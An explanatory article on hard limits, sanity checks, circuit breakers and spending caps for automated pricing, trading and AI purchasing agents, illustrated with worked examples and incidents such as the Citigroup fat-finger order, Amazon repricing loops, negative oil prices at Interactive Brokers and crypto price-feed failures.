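# Hard limits, sanity checks and circuit breakers on automated pricing and spending

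## Kinds of limit and where they act

Software sets prices, sends orders to stock exchanges, approves card payments and bids for advertising space faster than people can watch. The firms that run this software, and the banks, exchanges and regulators around them, put limits on it. A limit is a rule that a computer applies to each price, order or payment, or to their total, and that blocks or stops the activity when some quantity passes a bound. Retailers set price floors, exchanges halt trading after steep falls, and card issuers cap how much can be spent on a card in a day. Without such rules, damage can be quick. In 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour. Companies now put the same kinds of limits on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks such as buying things without a person approving every step.

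Suppose the owner of a small shop lets a program reorder coffee, paper bags and cleaning supplies and pay by card. The owner is the program's *principal*, the person or firm it acts for. She gives it three rules: no order above $100, no more than $1,000 of orders in a day, and no price more than 20% above the item's recent average.

All three are *hard limits*, which block an action outright and cannot be overridden by the acting system. The price rule is also a *sanity check*, which tests a proposed price, size or payment against a *reference value*, here the recent average. If a pack of bags has averaged $10, the ceiling is $12, so a quote of $14 fails. A quote of $11.50 passes, but nine packs at that price come to $103.50, so the order limit blocks the purchase.

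The owner could also add a *soft limit*, which warns or asks for approval before an action goes ahead, such as holding orders above $60 until she approves them. A *velocity check* caps how many actions can happen, or how much money can move, in a set period, such as two orders in any ten minutes. By this definition, the $1,000 daily limit is also a velocity check. A *circuit breaker* stops activity for a time once a measured quantity crosses a threshold. For example, if suppliers' prices rise by 10% within an hour, the program buys nothing until the afternoon. A *kill switch* disconnects the program or cancels all its outstanding orders at once. *Pacing* is gentler and spreads a budget over time. With $1,000 to spend over ten opening hours, a paced program holds back whenever its spending runs ahead of $100 an hour.

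Hard limits, sanity checks and circuit breakers differ in whether they act before or after an action, whether they cover one action or a running total, whether they refuse, warn or halt, and who can change them.

### Before the action or after it

A check that runs before the order goes out can prevent the loss altogether, but it can use only what the system knows at that moment. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), a guide from the futures industry's trade association, recommends applying maximum order sizes and price tolerances before the trade, and credit limits, which cap what a customer may owe a broker, after it. A customer may trade through several systems and brokers, so calculating the full debt requires information from all of them.

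The shop has the same difficulty. If the owner pays some suppliers by bank transfer, a card limit misses those payments, and the owner can find the day's true total only by comparing invoices with the program's log in the evening. FIA recommends a similar comparison for traders, who can check their own records against the exchange's independent report of each trade as it happens.

A check that runs before a purchase is approved can still miss part of the cost. Stripe, a payments company that issues cards for businesses, tests each purchase against the card's limits before approving it. But merchants can post tips and fees later that push spending past the limit, according to Stripe's *Issuing spending controls*.

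### One action or a running total

A limit on single orders is easy to get around, by accident or on purpose. If the shop's program cannot place one order for $300, it can still place four orders of $75 each. *Mind the gaps*, Deloitte's commentary on European guidance for trading firms, gives a cumulative check as the remedy, so that nobody can escape a limit by splitting an order.

The effect of a limit on a running total depends on what the total includes. Suppose the program has paid for $850 of goods today and has sent another $120 of orders that suppliers have not yet charged. That $120 is *in-flight exposure*, meaning orders, bids or payments already sent but not yet counted against the limit. If the program now proposes a $60 order, a counter that includes only completed payments adds it to $850 and allows it, and the day ends over the limit at $1,030. A counter that also includes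 outstanding orders starts from $970 and blocks it. FIA recommends the second method for traders. A check on a trader's maximum position should include working orders, which are at the exchange but not yet matched with a counterparty, as though all of them would go through.

*Exposure* is the broader figure, the most that could be lost or owed on what has been done and what is still outstanding. It can far exceed today's payments. If the program signs up for a $40-a-month coffee subscription with a twelve-month minimum, the first payment passes all the owner's rules, but the shop is now obliged to pay $480 in total. A *commitment* is an obligation like this, taken on now and liable to cost money later, and a limit that counts only payments misses most of it.

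### Refuse, warn or halt

An error at Citigroup's London arm on 2 May 2022 shows the difference between hard and soft limits. A trader meaning to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million typed a figure into the field for number of units instead of the field for value, which created a basket worth $444 billion. The system showed a single pop-up with 711 warnings, and only the first 18 lines were visible without scrolling. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2024) found that the trader overrode every soft warning. Two hard blocks, which the trader could not override, stopped $248 billion of the basket.

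Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of a $444 billion order to sell a basket of shares. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares across European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order, according to Financial Institutions News' *FCA and PRA fine £60m for failures in trading systems and controls* (2024). A hard block on the order's total value would have rejected the whole basket, but there was none.

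The soft limits failed because the trader could override them without reading them. That is a fault of this pop-up, and a single clear question about a $444 billion order might well have worked, but any soft limit depends on the attention of the person who answers it. ESMA (2026), the European Union's markets regulator, published guidance on algorithmic trading in February. According to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's summary, ESMA considers hard blocks mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks.

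Refusals and warnings apply to the current order, while a halt stops the orders that would follow, which suits a system that is malfunctioning more generally. FIA describes a limit on repeated executions that switches a strategy off after a set number of identical trades with no human involved, until an authorized person turns it back on. On futures exchanges, a circuit breaker typically pauses trading for minutes after the price moves, for example, 5% or more from the previous settlement price. In FIA's account, a kill switch has no such threshold. A person decides to use it as a last resort, and it may still let through orders that reduce risk.

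### Who can change it

A limit is hard only for those who cannot get past it. If the shop's $100 rule is in a settings file that the program can edit, the rule holds only as long as the program doesn't change it. If the rule is set on the card, a bug in the program cannot change it. Stripe's *Issuing for agents* provides such cards for AI agents, each with a spending limit and valid for one use. Another approach is a *mandate*, a signed, machine-readable statement of what an AI agent may buy and within what bounds. Whoever receives the agent's order can check it against the mandate.

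Usually, any of several parties could control a limit. Cross River, an American bank that issues cards, lets cardholders set their own budgets and lets partner firms set budgets for their customers, according to its *Velocity controls* documentation. The payments firm Checkout.com reserves some controls for itself, according to *Card controls*, and customers can add stricter ones but cannot loosen or delete Checkout.com's. FIA wants the staff who manage position limits to be independent of trading wherever possible, and a trader should not be able to override a kill switch that the broker has activated. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) classes a new threshold or a change to kill-switch logic as a material change, which the firm must timestamp, approve and record.

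But in a 2025 review, the FCA found that some trading firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned their controls, according to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*.

The rules for lifting a limit matter as much as the amount. Google Cloud sells a monthly spending cap that pauses a service once estimated costs pass the amount the customer set. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that anyone with the right permission can lift the cap, but that lifting it, even to finish one urgent job, removes the limit for the rest of the month unless someone raises the amount.

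The owner's rules, with a few of the possible additions, sort as follows.

| Rule on the shop's program | When it acts | What it covers | Effect | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 an order | Before | One order | Refuses | Owner |
| Price at most 20% above average | Before | One order | Refuses | Owner |
| Approval above $60 | Before | One order | Asks | Owner, or a manager she names |
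| $1,000 a day on the card | Before, using a count of earlier orders | Running total | Refuses | Owner, through the card issuer |
| Stop after ten identical orders | After the tenth | Running count | Halts | Owner, who also restarts it |
| Kill switch | After | Everything outstanding | Halts | Owner or card issuer |

### How far spending can pass a limit

A program can overshoot a spending limit if the running total is updated late. Suppose a shop's only rule is a $1,000 daily limit, its count of spending arrives ten minutes late, and a fault makes the program send one $50 order every minute. After twenty minutes the program has spent $1,000, but the counter shows only $500, so the orders continue. When the counter reaches $1,000 at minute thirty, the program has spent $1,500.

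In general, if *L* is the limit, *r* the rate of spending and *d* the delay in counting it, spending at the stop can reach

$$L + r \times d.$$

The second term is the *overshoot*, the amount by which spending passes the limit before the stop takes effect. It does not depend on the limit, so if the owner had set a limit of $100 a day, the same fault would have cost $600.

Ten minutes is a real figure. Stephen and Babar (2026), in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, announced caps on what developers spend on Google's Gemini AI models, with a delay of about ten minutes and the overage at the customer's expense. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who reported charges growing by $200 in twenty minutes. If that was the true rate of spending, $10 a minute, the overshoot would be about $100.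 Stripe's card totals lag by up to 30 seconds. Google Cloud's actual cost figures can take a day or more, which is why its caps use quicker estimates where it has them; for other services the cap waits for the slower figures. For a $1,000 limit and a fault that spends $50 a minute, the differences are large:

| Delay in counting | Example | Spending at the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | Stripe card totals | $1,025 |
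| 10 minutes | Gemini caps in Stephen and Babar | $1,500 |
| 24 hours | Actual cost data at Google Cloud | $73,000 |

Google advises customers to set the cap slightly below the most they can afford. Under the rule, the shop needs a cap of $500 to keep the total under $1,000 with a ten-minute delay, and no cap is low enough with a one-day delay. The rule has to use the spending rate during a fault, which nobody knows in advance and which may be many times the normal rate. A velocity check limits that rate. If the program can send at most two orders of $100 in any ten minutes, the overshoot during a ten-minute delay cannot pass $200, whatever the fault. The check works because the program can count orders as it sends them, even if the final bill comes later.

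Stopping new activity also leaves existing activity running. When a cap triggers, Google Cloud still completes and charges for requests already under way, and it keeps billing for storage and other fixed services. These charges are in addition to the overshoot.

### When the check itself is unavailable

If the database that holds the average for the shop's price rule is down, the program can *fail closed*, blocking purchases until the check works again, or *fail open*, letting them through unchecked. Failing closed may leave the shop without coffee, while failing open removes the protection when something has already broken.

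FIA mostly favors failing closed. It says a system should send no orders in an instrument that has no size limit, and should block orders while someone investigates prices that look stale. Stripe takes a middle course by applying a default limit of $500 a day to a new card if its owner sets none. An administrative step can also make a limit fail open. If a customer moves a Google Cloud project to a different billing account while its cap is in force, the cap lifts and charges resume.

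Blocking everything is not always the safe choice. FIA thinks a cap on the number of messages a trader may send should never reject a cancellation, since a cancellation withdraws an order from the market. Exchanges can also cancel a trader's orders automatically when the connection drops, but FIA wants this to be optional because it adds risk for some traders. Likewise, the sensible default for the shop is to let the program cancel orders but not place them when the database is down.

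### Alerts, and what a limit leaves alone

An alert tells someone that spending has reached a set amount but does not stop it. Google Cloud's *Create, edit, or delete budgets and budget alerts* describes budgets that by default send e-mails at 50%, 90% and 100% of the amount while the service keeps running. A customer can make these alerts part of a limit by connecting the notifications to code that shuts off billing. Google now offers both alerts and caps. Nambi (2026), in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*, lists alerts about unusual spending under "detect" and caps under "enforce".

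Suppose the owner replaces her daily limit with an e-mail alert at $1,000. The count runs ten minutes late, the e-mail arrives at 3 a.m., and she reads it at 7 a.m. By the overshoot rule, a 250-minute delay at $50 a minute adds $12,500, so the shop has spent $13,500 by the time she reads it. A soft limit would have held any order that needed her approval while she slept.

Even when it works perfectly, a hard limit only caps losses and does not improve the program's decisions. If the program confuses two sizes of coffee filter, it can place ten $100 orders a day for the wrong one, at the usual price, and pass all three of the owner's rules. After a week she has $7,000 of filters she can't use. The rules can also block good purchases. If a poor harvest raises the price of coffee by 25%, the price check refuses every order, including the ones the shop needs to stay open. A tighter limit reduces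 the worst possible loss but blocks more good purchases.

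## Price floors and ceilings, and what happens when the bound is wrong

The shop's 20% rule limits the price its program pays. Programs that set the price a seller charges need both a minimum and a maximum. On online marketplaces such as Amazon, several sellers often list the same item, and many use *repricing software*, which changes a seller's prices automatically when competitors change theirs. The seller chooses a rule, such as "one cent below the cheapest rival", and gives the software a minimum and a maximum price. Amazon's instructions for its own repricing tool, Automate Pricing, require a minimum for each product but make the maximum optional.

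If *q* is the price the rule proposes, *m* the minimum and *M* the maximum, the software lists the item at

$$p = \min(M, \max(m, q)).$$

Suppose a seller of desk lamps uses software that prices one cent below the cheapest rival, with a minimum of $22.36 and a maximum of $35. When the rival charges $25, the software lists the lamp at $24.99. When the rival cuts its price to $21, the software lists the lamp at $22.36 instead of $20.99, and the seller probably loses some sales. When the rival raises its price to $90, the software lists the lamp at $35.

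A rival's price of $90 for the lamp may not be a serious offer. Some sellers who run out of stock raise the price steeply to avoid sales instead of taking the listing down, according to Wiser, a company that sells pricing software. A program with no maximum would raise its price too, and could lose sales while its own seller had plenty of lamps in stock.

If two sellers each undercut the other by a cent, their prices fall until one of them reaches its minimum. With minimums of $22.36 and $19, the first seller stops at $22.36 and the second settles at $22.35, well above its own limit. If neither has a minimum, the two rules can push the price down to a cent.

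### Deriving a floor

An Amazon employee replying to Seller_BjZALyPnGOMLT on Amazon's seller forum defined the minimum price as the item's cost plus Amazon's fees plus the smallest profit the seller will accept. Sellers who ship their own orders must also add the shipping cost. Marketplaces usually charge part of their fee as a percentage of the sale price, so the floor and the fee depend on each other.

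Let *c* be the cost of the item, *s* the shipping, *f* the fixed fee, *r* the percentage fee and *g* the smallest acceptable profit. From a price *p* the seller keeps *p* − *rp* − *f* − *s* − *c*, which must come to at least *g*. Solving for the lowest such price gives

$$m = \frac{c + s + f + g}{1 - r}.$$

In this invented example, the lamp costs $12, shipping is $4, the fixed fee is $1, the percentage fee is 15% and the seller wants at least $2 in profit per lamp. The floor is $19 / 0.85, or $22.36 after rounding up. The break-even price is $17 / 0.85, or $20. A seller who simply adds 15% to the $19 gets $21.85 and earns only $1.57 per lamp, because the marketplace takes 15% of the price, not of the $19.

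The floor is right only while the costs used to calculate it stay the same. If the courier's charge rises from $4 to $7, the break-even price rises to $23.53, and the seller loses 99 cents on every lamp sold at the old floor of $22.36. The software keeps using the old floor until the seller changes it. The low price also attracts buyers, since rivals who have updated their own floors will be charging more.

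A floor can also be too high. Suppose the lamp goes out of fashion and the market price settles at $18. The software keeps the price at $22.36 and sells nothing. But the seller has already spent the $12, and a sale at $18 would bring in $10.30 after fees and shipping, which is better than leaving the lamp unsold. For stock that the seller cannot return and will not reorder, the formula should leave out the purchase cost, and any price above $5.88 is better than keeping the lamp. The same item can therefore need one floor while the seller is restocking it and a much lower one during a clearance. The same arithmetic applies to AI agents that haggle with customers, and such agents have sold goods below cost.

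### A missing ceiling and a missing floor

In 2011 two sellers on Amazon offered new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology textbook. A member of Eisen's laboratory found the listings when trying to buy a copy (Eisen, 2011, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*). One seller's program set its price at 99.83% of the other's, and the other's set its price at about 127% of the first, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.27, and some fifty rounds would turn $135 into more than $23 million. The price peaked on 18 April, when someone at the first seller noticed and cut it to $106.23. The other program immediately lowered its price to $134.97. Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* quotes Eisen as saying that the programs lacked a "built-in sanity check". A ceiling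 in either program would have limited both prices. If the second seller had set a maximum of $200, the first seller's price would have stopped at $199.66.

A price set too high may lose a seller little, since nobody has to buy, but when a floor is missing, customers take the goods. Between 7 and 8 p.m. on Friday 12 December 2014, a fault in a repricing tool called RepricerExpress cut the prices of goods on Amazon's British site to as little as a penny, according to Channel 4 News' *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (2014). The company's website had described the service as "risk free and safe in every way". Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) blamed a self-reinforcing loop in which the tool kept lowering prices, and reported losses of up to $30,000 for some sellers. The Independent's *Amazon 1p glitch* reported that shoppers bought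 things they did not want, including an incense holder.

Amazon told the Daily Mail that it had cancelled the vast majority of the affected orders, according to EcommerceBytes, a news site for online sellers. Cancelling helps only while the goods are still in the warehouse. Go2Games, a video game retailer, told Channel 4 News that it had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of goods. EcommerceBytes carried advice that sellers post goods themselves, because they can then check the sale prices before posting, which sellers who use Amazon's warehouses cannot do.

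The same advice recommended repricing tools that double- or triple-check that every price is within the seller's range. That is sensible, but a check inside a faulty program can fail along with the program. Any minimums the sellers had set in RepricerExpress did not stop the penny prices from reaching Amazon. The second check is safer in the marketplace. Sellers can record a minimum and a maximum price with Amazon, and if repricing software then sends a price outside that range, Amazon takes the listing off sale until the seller corrects it, as Repricer.com's *Potential pricing errors* explains.

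Aura, another repricing company, advises against recording the limits at Amazon, because its software has access only to the limits set in Aura. If the seller lowers the lamp's minimum to $21 in Aura but forgets the $22.36 minimum at Amazon, Aura may send a price of $21.50, and the lamp goes off sale until the seller reactivates it by hand. This is a nuisance, and it may be a large one for a seller with thousands of products. But the limits at Amazon still work when the repricing software is broken, so a seller who deletes them has no protection against a failure like the one on 12 December 2014.

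Amazon also runs its own price checks, using reference values the seller does not choose. Seller_GK5kQEXpZI6fr, in *Listing de-activated due to potential high pricing error*, complained that Amazon had taken down a product with a recommended price of £149 because it expected a price of £50, less than the seller had paid for it. Another seller replied that Amazon itself had last sold the item for £50, in April. Nobody confirmed either statement, but the explanation is plausible, because using a single clearance price as the reference value can make normal prices look like errors.

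### Two tiers of cap in wholesale electricity

The lamp seller's bounds affect only that seller, but in a wholesale electricity market a bound on one offer can change the price everyone pays. The companies that run regional grids in the United States collect offers from power plants and accept the cheapest first until supply meets demand. The last offer they need sets the price at each location, and every plant that runs there receives it. One inflated offer can therefore raise the total bill, and caps on offers guard against that.

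For years, power plants' offers were usually capped at $1,000 per megawatt-hour (MWh), even though a plant's fuel could cost more than that. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC, 2016) found that the caps in some markets could produce unjust and unreasonable rates, and that a large difference between neighboring markets' caps could also cause problems. *Offer Caps in Markets Operated by Regional Transmission Organizations* sets out FERC's new rule, which lets a plant offer up to $1,000 without proving its costs. Above $1,000, the grid company must verify that the offer reflects the plant's costs. Any part of an offer above $2,000 cannot raise the market price, even if the offer is verified.

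In the terms used so far, the $1,000 threshold is a soft limit, since an offer can pass it with approval, and the $2,000 threshold is a hard limit on the market price. The plant's own payment has no such limit. If a plant with verified costs above $2,000 has to run, it receives the market price plus an *uplift payment* for the difference, according to Akin Gump's *FERC Adopts New Regulations Allowing Higher-Priced Energy Offers in Organized Electricity Markets*, a law firm's summary. Four invented offers show the effect:

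| Offer per MWh | Costs verified? | Highest market price the offer can set | Uplift if the plant runs at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | Not needed | $300 | None |
| $1,400 | Yes | $1,400 | None |
| $1,400 | No | $1,000 | None |
| $2,600 | Yes | $2,000 | $600 |

Suppose the grid needs 1,000 MWh in an hour, and 40 MWh of that has to come from the $2,600 plant. Every plant receives $2,000 per MWh, for a total of $2 million, and the uplift adds $24,000. If the $2,600 offer had set the price, the bill would have been $2.6 million. Under the old $1,000 cap, the expensive plant would have lost $1,600 on each MWh and would have had good reason not to run.

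The verification is a sanity check against the plant's own costs. PJM's *Energy Offer Verification* describes how the grid company, which covers much of the eastern United States, has applied it since April 2018. If an offer above $1,000 fails the first check, PJM reduces it to $1,000, and the seller can then request an exception with supporting documents. A later FERC order allows the check to use expected costs as well as actual ones, because a plant has to make its offer before it knows its exact fuel cost. The order exempts imported power, which can come in above $1,000 without verification. FERC also expects grid companies to keep ranking plants by their true costs above $2,000, because otherwise a plant that costs $5,000 per MWh to run would rank equally with one that costs $2,600.

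### Texas in February 2021

Most of Texas is on a separate power grid, where the price cap in early 2021 was $9,000 per MWh. In February, a winter storm knocked out power plants across the state, and the grid operator, ERCOT, cut off millions of people to keep the system from collapsing. The pricing software did not count customers without power as demand, so it set prices well below the cap during the shortage. The state's utility commission considered those prices wrong and ordered ERCOT to raise them to the cap, where they stayed for more than three days.

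A cap on price does not limit the total bill, which also depends on quantity and time. During the February 2021 winter storm in Texas, a supplier that had promised its customers 100 MW more than it had bought in advance would have owed $900,000 an hour at the cap of $9,000 per MWh, or $64.8 million over 72 hours. Brazos Electric, the state's largest power cooperative, filed for bankruptcy within weeks. The state's utility commission cut the cap to $5,000, effective January 2022. A 2021 state law, Senate Bill 3, also required a limit based on time, so a lower emergency cap now applies once the price has spent 12 hours at the high cap within a 24-hour period. If the lower cap is $2,000, the same supplier would pay for 12 hours at $5,000 per MWh and 60 hours at $2,000, a total of $18 million.

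The time rule works like a circuit breaker, except that it lowers the price and lets trading continue. But it weakens the incentive to produce more and consume less during the shortage. The law partly addresses this by letting generators recover verifiable operating costs above the emergency cap, much as the federal uplift payment does.

### Oil below zero

The Texas commission deliberately applied its cap. Other bounds come from assumptions so ordinary that nobody thinks of them as limits, such as that a price cannot be negative.

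A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. On 20 April 2020, the May contract for West Texas Intermediate, the benchmark American crude oil, was a day from expiring. Anyone still holding it at expiry would have to take delivery of oil. Storage was a problem and the pandemic had slowed the economy. In the final minutes of trading the price fell below zero, so holders were paying others to take the contract. It settled at minus $37.63 a barrel.

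Interactive Brokers, an American brokerage, did not let customers keep that contract so close to expiry, but hundreds of them held two related contracts that paid out in cash and took their final price from it. According to *In the Matter of Interactive Brokers LLC* (2021), an order by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American futures regulator, the firm's market-data system treated the negative prices as errors and rejected them. Customers could not see those prices or place orders with a negative limit price, and once the price was below zero they could not enter orders to sell what they held. Some managed to buy at negative prices. The system that valued accounts did not receive the negative prices either, so it overstated the value of customers' accounts and did not trigger the automatic sales the firm normally made when an account fell short.

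The data system's sanity check worked as configured, but its bound was wrong. The error was costly because the bound also blocked sales, the only orders that would have reduced customers' exposure. FIA advises that a message cap should never reject a cancellation, and the same reasoning applies here.

A second flaw made the losses larger. To open a position, a customer must put up a deposit called *margin*. The firm's normal requirement for one of the two contracts was $8,462.50 that day, but its software required only the contract's full value if that was lower. This rule makes sense only if the price cannot fall below zero, because otherwise the buyer can lose more than the full value. As the price fell, the deposit shrank, and customers could open more than three times as many contracts as usual.

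The contract covers 1,000 barrels, so at $2.50 a barrel it was worth $2,500. A customer with $34,000 could normally have bought four contracts, but at that price the software allowed thirteen. Each contract lost $40,130 by settlement, so the customer lost about $522,000 on thirteen contracts instead of about $161,000 on four.

Crude oil traded below zero for 22 minutes, after the exchange had warned of negative prices in notices on 3, 8 and 15 April. Interactive Brokers had begun changing and testing its software but had not put the changes for crude oil into use. Its customers lost more than $82.57 million, which the firm repaid to 272 of them. The CFTC fined the firm $1.75 million, and it neither admitted nor denied the findings. The firm said it had paid $102 million in restitution altogether, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Interactive Brokers fined $1.75 million for lapses when oil fell*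 (2021).

### A floor that hid a crash

Two years after Interactive Brokers' customers were unable to act on the real price, cryptocurrency lending platforms kept using a wrong one. Users of these platforms deposit tokens as collateral and borrow other tokens against them. Many platforms value the collateral using Chainlink, a service that publishes prices to blockchains. In 2022 Chainlink's price feeds had a minimum and a maximum. Chainlink said the minimum was there to "protect against flash crashes and other forms of market manipulation", according to The Record's *Collapse of Luna cryptocurrency leads to $11 million exploit on Venus Protocol* (2022). Without a minimum, an attacker who pushed a token's price to almost nothing for a few seconds might cause a platform to sell off its users' collateral needlessly.

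In May 2022 a token called LUNA collapsed to a fraction of a cent, after trading at almost $120 a month earlier. The price floor for LUNA was $0.10, according to Rekt's *Blizz Finance, Venus Protocol*, an anonymous account of the losses.

Chainlink's program takes the median of the prices that its data sources report and rejects the update if the median is below the minimum or above the maximum, which leaves the last accepted price in place. CodeHawks' *Price Oracles will return the wrong price for asset* (2023) reproduces the line of code that shows this. It is consistent with the report from Venus Protocol, one of the lending platforms, that the feed stuck at $0.107, slightly above the minimum, at about 09:20 UTC on 12 May.

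Venus kept lending, and by the time the market price was about $0.01, two accounts had deposited 230 million LUNA. The platform valued the deposits at more than $24 million, but they were worth about $2.3 million at the market price. The accounts borrowed about $13.5 million in other tokens against them, and their owners had no reason to repay the loans because the collateral they would forfeit was worth much less. Venus noticed the price gap after four hours and paused the platform at about 15:15, nearly six hours after the feed stuck. It later put the shortfall at about $14.2 million.

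Blizz Finance, a smaller platform, lost more than $8.3 million in the same way and closed down. Its *timelock*, a compulsory waiting period before changes to the platform take effect, kept it from reacting in time, according to Rekt. Venus had a separate emergency control that could pause everything at once. A timelock makes sense for most settings because it gives users time to object, but an emergency pause has to be exempt.

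The feed failed closed by withholding any price below its minimum, while the lending platforms failed open by treating the last published price as current. Each choice is defensible on its own. Rekt blamed Chainlink for not changing the minimum once LUNA was clearly not going to recover, and the platforms for having no automatic stop of their own. Chainlink said it had reminded users to pause, and that some had already done so. The platforms had the better chance to prevent the loss, because a lender can stop lending when the price looks old, whereas a feed can only publish or withhold a price.

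Venus promised to add that kind of stop. If a feed stops updating or differs too much from the market price, an alert goes to the operators and a second feed takes over. If there is no second feed, the market for that token pauses. Chainlink has since dropped the minimum and maximum on most of its feeds. Chainlink's *Data Feeds API Reference* tells developers to decide whether they need a circuit breaker and to build it themselves.

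### A ceiling that fell below the market price

Fixed bounds go out of date, so an obvious remedy is to let a program update them. That went wrong in March 2026 at Aave, another lending platform. Borrowers there use a token called wstETH as collateral, whose exchange rate against a related token, stETH, rises slowly as it earns interest. Aave puts a ceiling on the rate it will accept, because an attacker who could inflate the rate could borrow against value that did not exist. The ceiling starts from a past rate *R*₀ at time *t*₀ and grows at a fixed yearly pace *g*:

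$$R_{\max} = R_0\left(1 + g\,\frac{t - t_0}{1\ \text{year}}\right).$$

The formula works only if *R*₀ was the rate at *t*₀. On 10 March an automated program run by Chaos Labs, Aave's main risk manager, tried to update *t*₀ to the date seven days earlier and *R*₀ to the rate on that date, 1.2282. The stored *R*₀ was 1.1572, and a safety rule let it rise by no more than 3% every three days, so it reached only 1.1919 while *t*₀ moved the whole way. Seven days' growth from 1.1919 gave a ceiling of about 1.1939, below the true rate of about 1.23. Aave used the ceiling and valued everyone's wstETH about 2.85% too low, according to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* (2026).

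A drop of 2.85% matters to people who have borrowed close to their limit. Aave uses a health factor to compare each borrower's collateral with their debt. When it falls below 1, outsiders may repay part of the debt and take collateral at a discount. The drop lowered a health factor of 1.02 to about 0.99 without any change in the market. Outsiders took 10,938 wstETH, worth about $26 million, from 34 accounts. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) reported that figure as the accounts' loss, but much of it went toward repaying the borrowers' own debts. The outsiders' gain of about 499 ETH is closer to the real damage. Aave recovered about 141 ETH of this and planned to compensate the borrowers for the rest.

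Chaos Labs blamed the incident on configuration, not on the design of the ceiling or of its own program. LlamaRisk, another of Aave's risk advisers, disagreed in its *Post-Mortem* (2026), arguing that the program sent an update that ignored the 3% rule, a known and unchanging part of the system. LlamaRisk has the stronger case, because no single update could have worked. The stored rate was so far behind that even two steps of 3% would have left it just short of 1.2282.

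It was the program's first update. LlamaRisk thought the mistake would have been exposed by a trial run on a copy of the system, or by a one-line test that the new ceiling was above the current rate. The test is safe even if an attacker has inflated the current rate, because it would then reject the new ceiling and leave the old one in force. LlamaRisk also wanted Aave to consider, before giving a program control of a limit, what would happen if the program sent the most extreme update the rules allow.

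### Telling an error from a crash

A floor in a price feed did harm in the LUNA case, but one could have prevented a loss at Moonwell, a lending platform. In February 2026 Moonwell valued a token called cbETH at just over $1 when its market price was about $2,200, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*. Bots and people exploited the error, leaving the platform with $1.78 million of debt that nobody would repay. A mispriced token had cost it almost $3.7 million the previous November. A floor of a few hundred dollars would have caught the February error.

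A price that falls by 99.95% may be an error, as at Moonwell, or real, as with LUNA, and a fixed floor treats both the same way. Stock exchanges partly avoid the problem by using bands that move with recent trades, and Venus's plan relies on comparing two sources. When the sources differ, or there is only one, the platform has to choose between trusting the new price, keeping the old one and stopping. Stopping is usually the least harmful, but it can also add to losses. While Venus was paused, nobody could sell off the collateral of borrowers in trouble, so if prices had kept falling, the lenders would have lost more.

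The worst choice is to ignore the market price. In late 2025, lenders on a platform called Euler had accepted $107 million of a token called xUSD as collateral, with its price fixed in the code at $1.27, according to *The xUSD collapse*, a commentary by the asset manager CoinShares. A fixed price is both a floor and a ceiling. When xUSD's market price fell, the platform still valued it at $1.27, so no loan appeared to be in trouble and lenders could not sell the collateral. *Institutionalizing risk curation in decentralized credit* (2025) describes how a price fixed in code can move the risk of a fall in value from the token's issuer to the people who lend against it.

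## Trading halts and price bands on stock exchanges

When a stock's price suddenly drops, the new price may be a mistake or it may reflect news, the same problem Venus and Moonwell had with tokens. American exchanges refuse trades far from the prices of the last few minutes. If orders stay at the edge of the allowed range for 15 seconds, the exchanges stop trading in the stock for at least five minutes. A separate rule halts the whole market after a steep fall.

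The rule for single stocks dates from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the prices of many American shares plunged and then quickly recovered. Exchanges first adopted a rule that paused a stock after a sharp move. In April 2013 they began to replace it with price bands, known as Limit Up-Limit Down. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, made the bands permanent in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). The bands prevent the bad trades that set off pauses under the old rule.

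### A band around each stock

The center of the band is a reference price *R*, the average price of the stock's trades over the past five minutes. With a percentage *k*, the band runs

$$\text{from } R(1-k) \text{ to } R(1+k).$$

A $50 stock with a 5% band can trade between $47.50 and $52.50. The band is a hard limit that applies on every American exchange from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m.

The percentage depends on the stock's previous closing price and its tier. Tier 1 contains the companies in two indexes of large American firms, the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, together with heavily traded exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose shares trade like a stock. Nearly everything else is in Tier 2. The LULD Plan's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), by the committee of exchanges that runs the system, gives these percentages:

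| Previous closing price | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less | 75% or 15 cents, whichever is less |

In the last 25 minutes of the day the Tier 1 percentages double, so the $50 stock can trade between $45 and $55.

The reference price changes only when the new average is at least 1% away from the old one. If the average falls from $50 to $49.60, the band stays the same, but if it falls to $49, the band moves to between $46.55 and $51.45.

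The band therefore limits how fast a price moves, but not how far. If a stock falls by a steady 1% a minute, its price stays about 2.5% below its five-minute average. Even if the reference price is another 1% out of date, the stock never touches a 5% band. After half an hour it has lost 26% without a trading pause. This is consistent with the band's purpose, since buyers have had half an hour to react.

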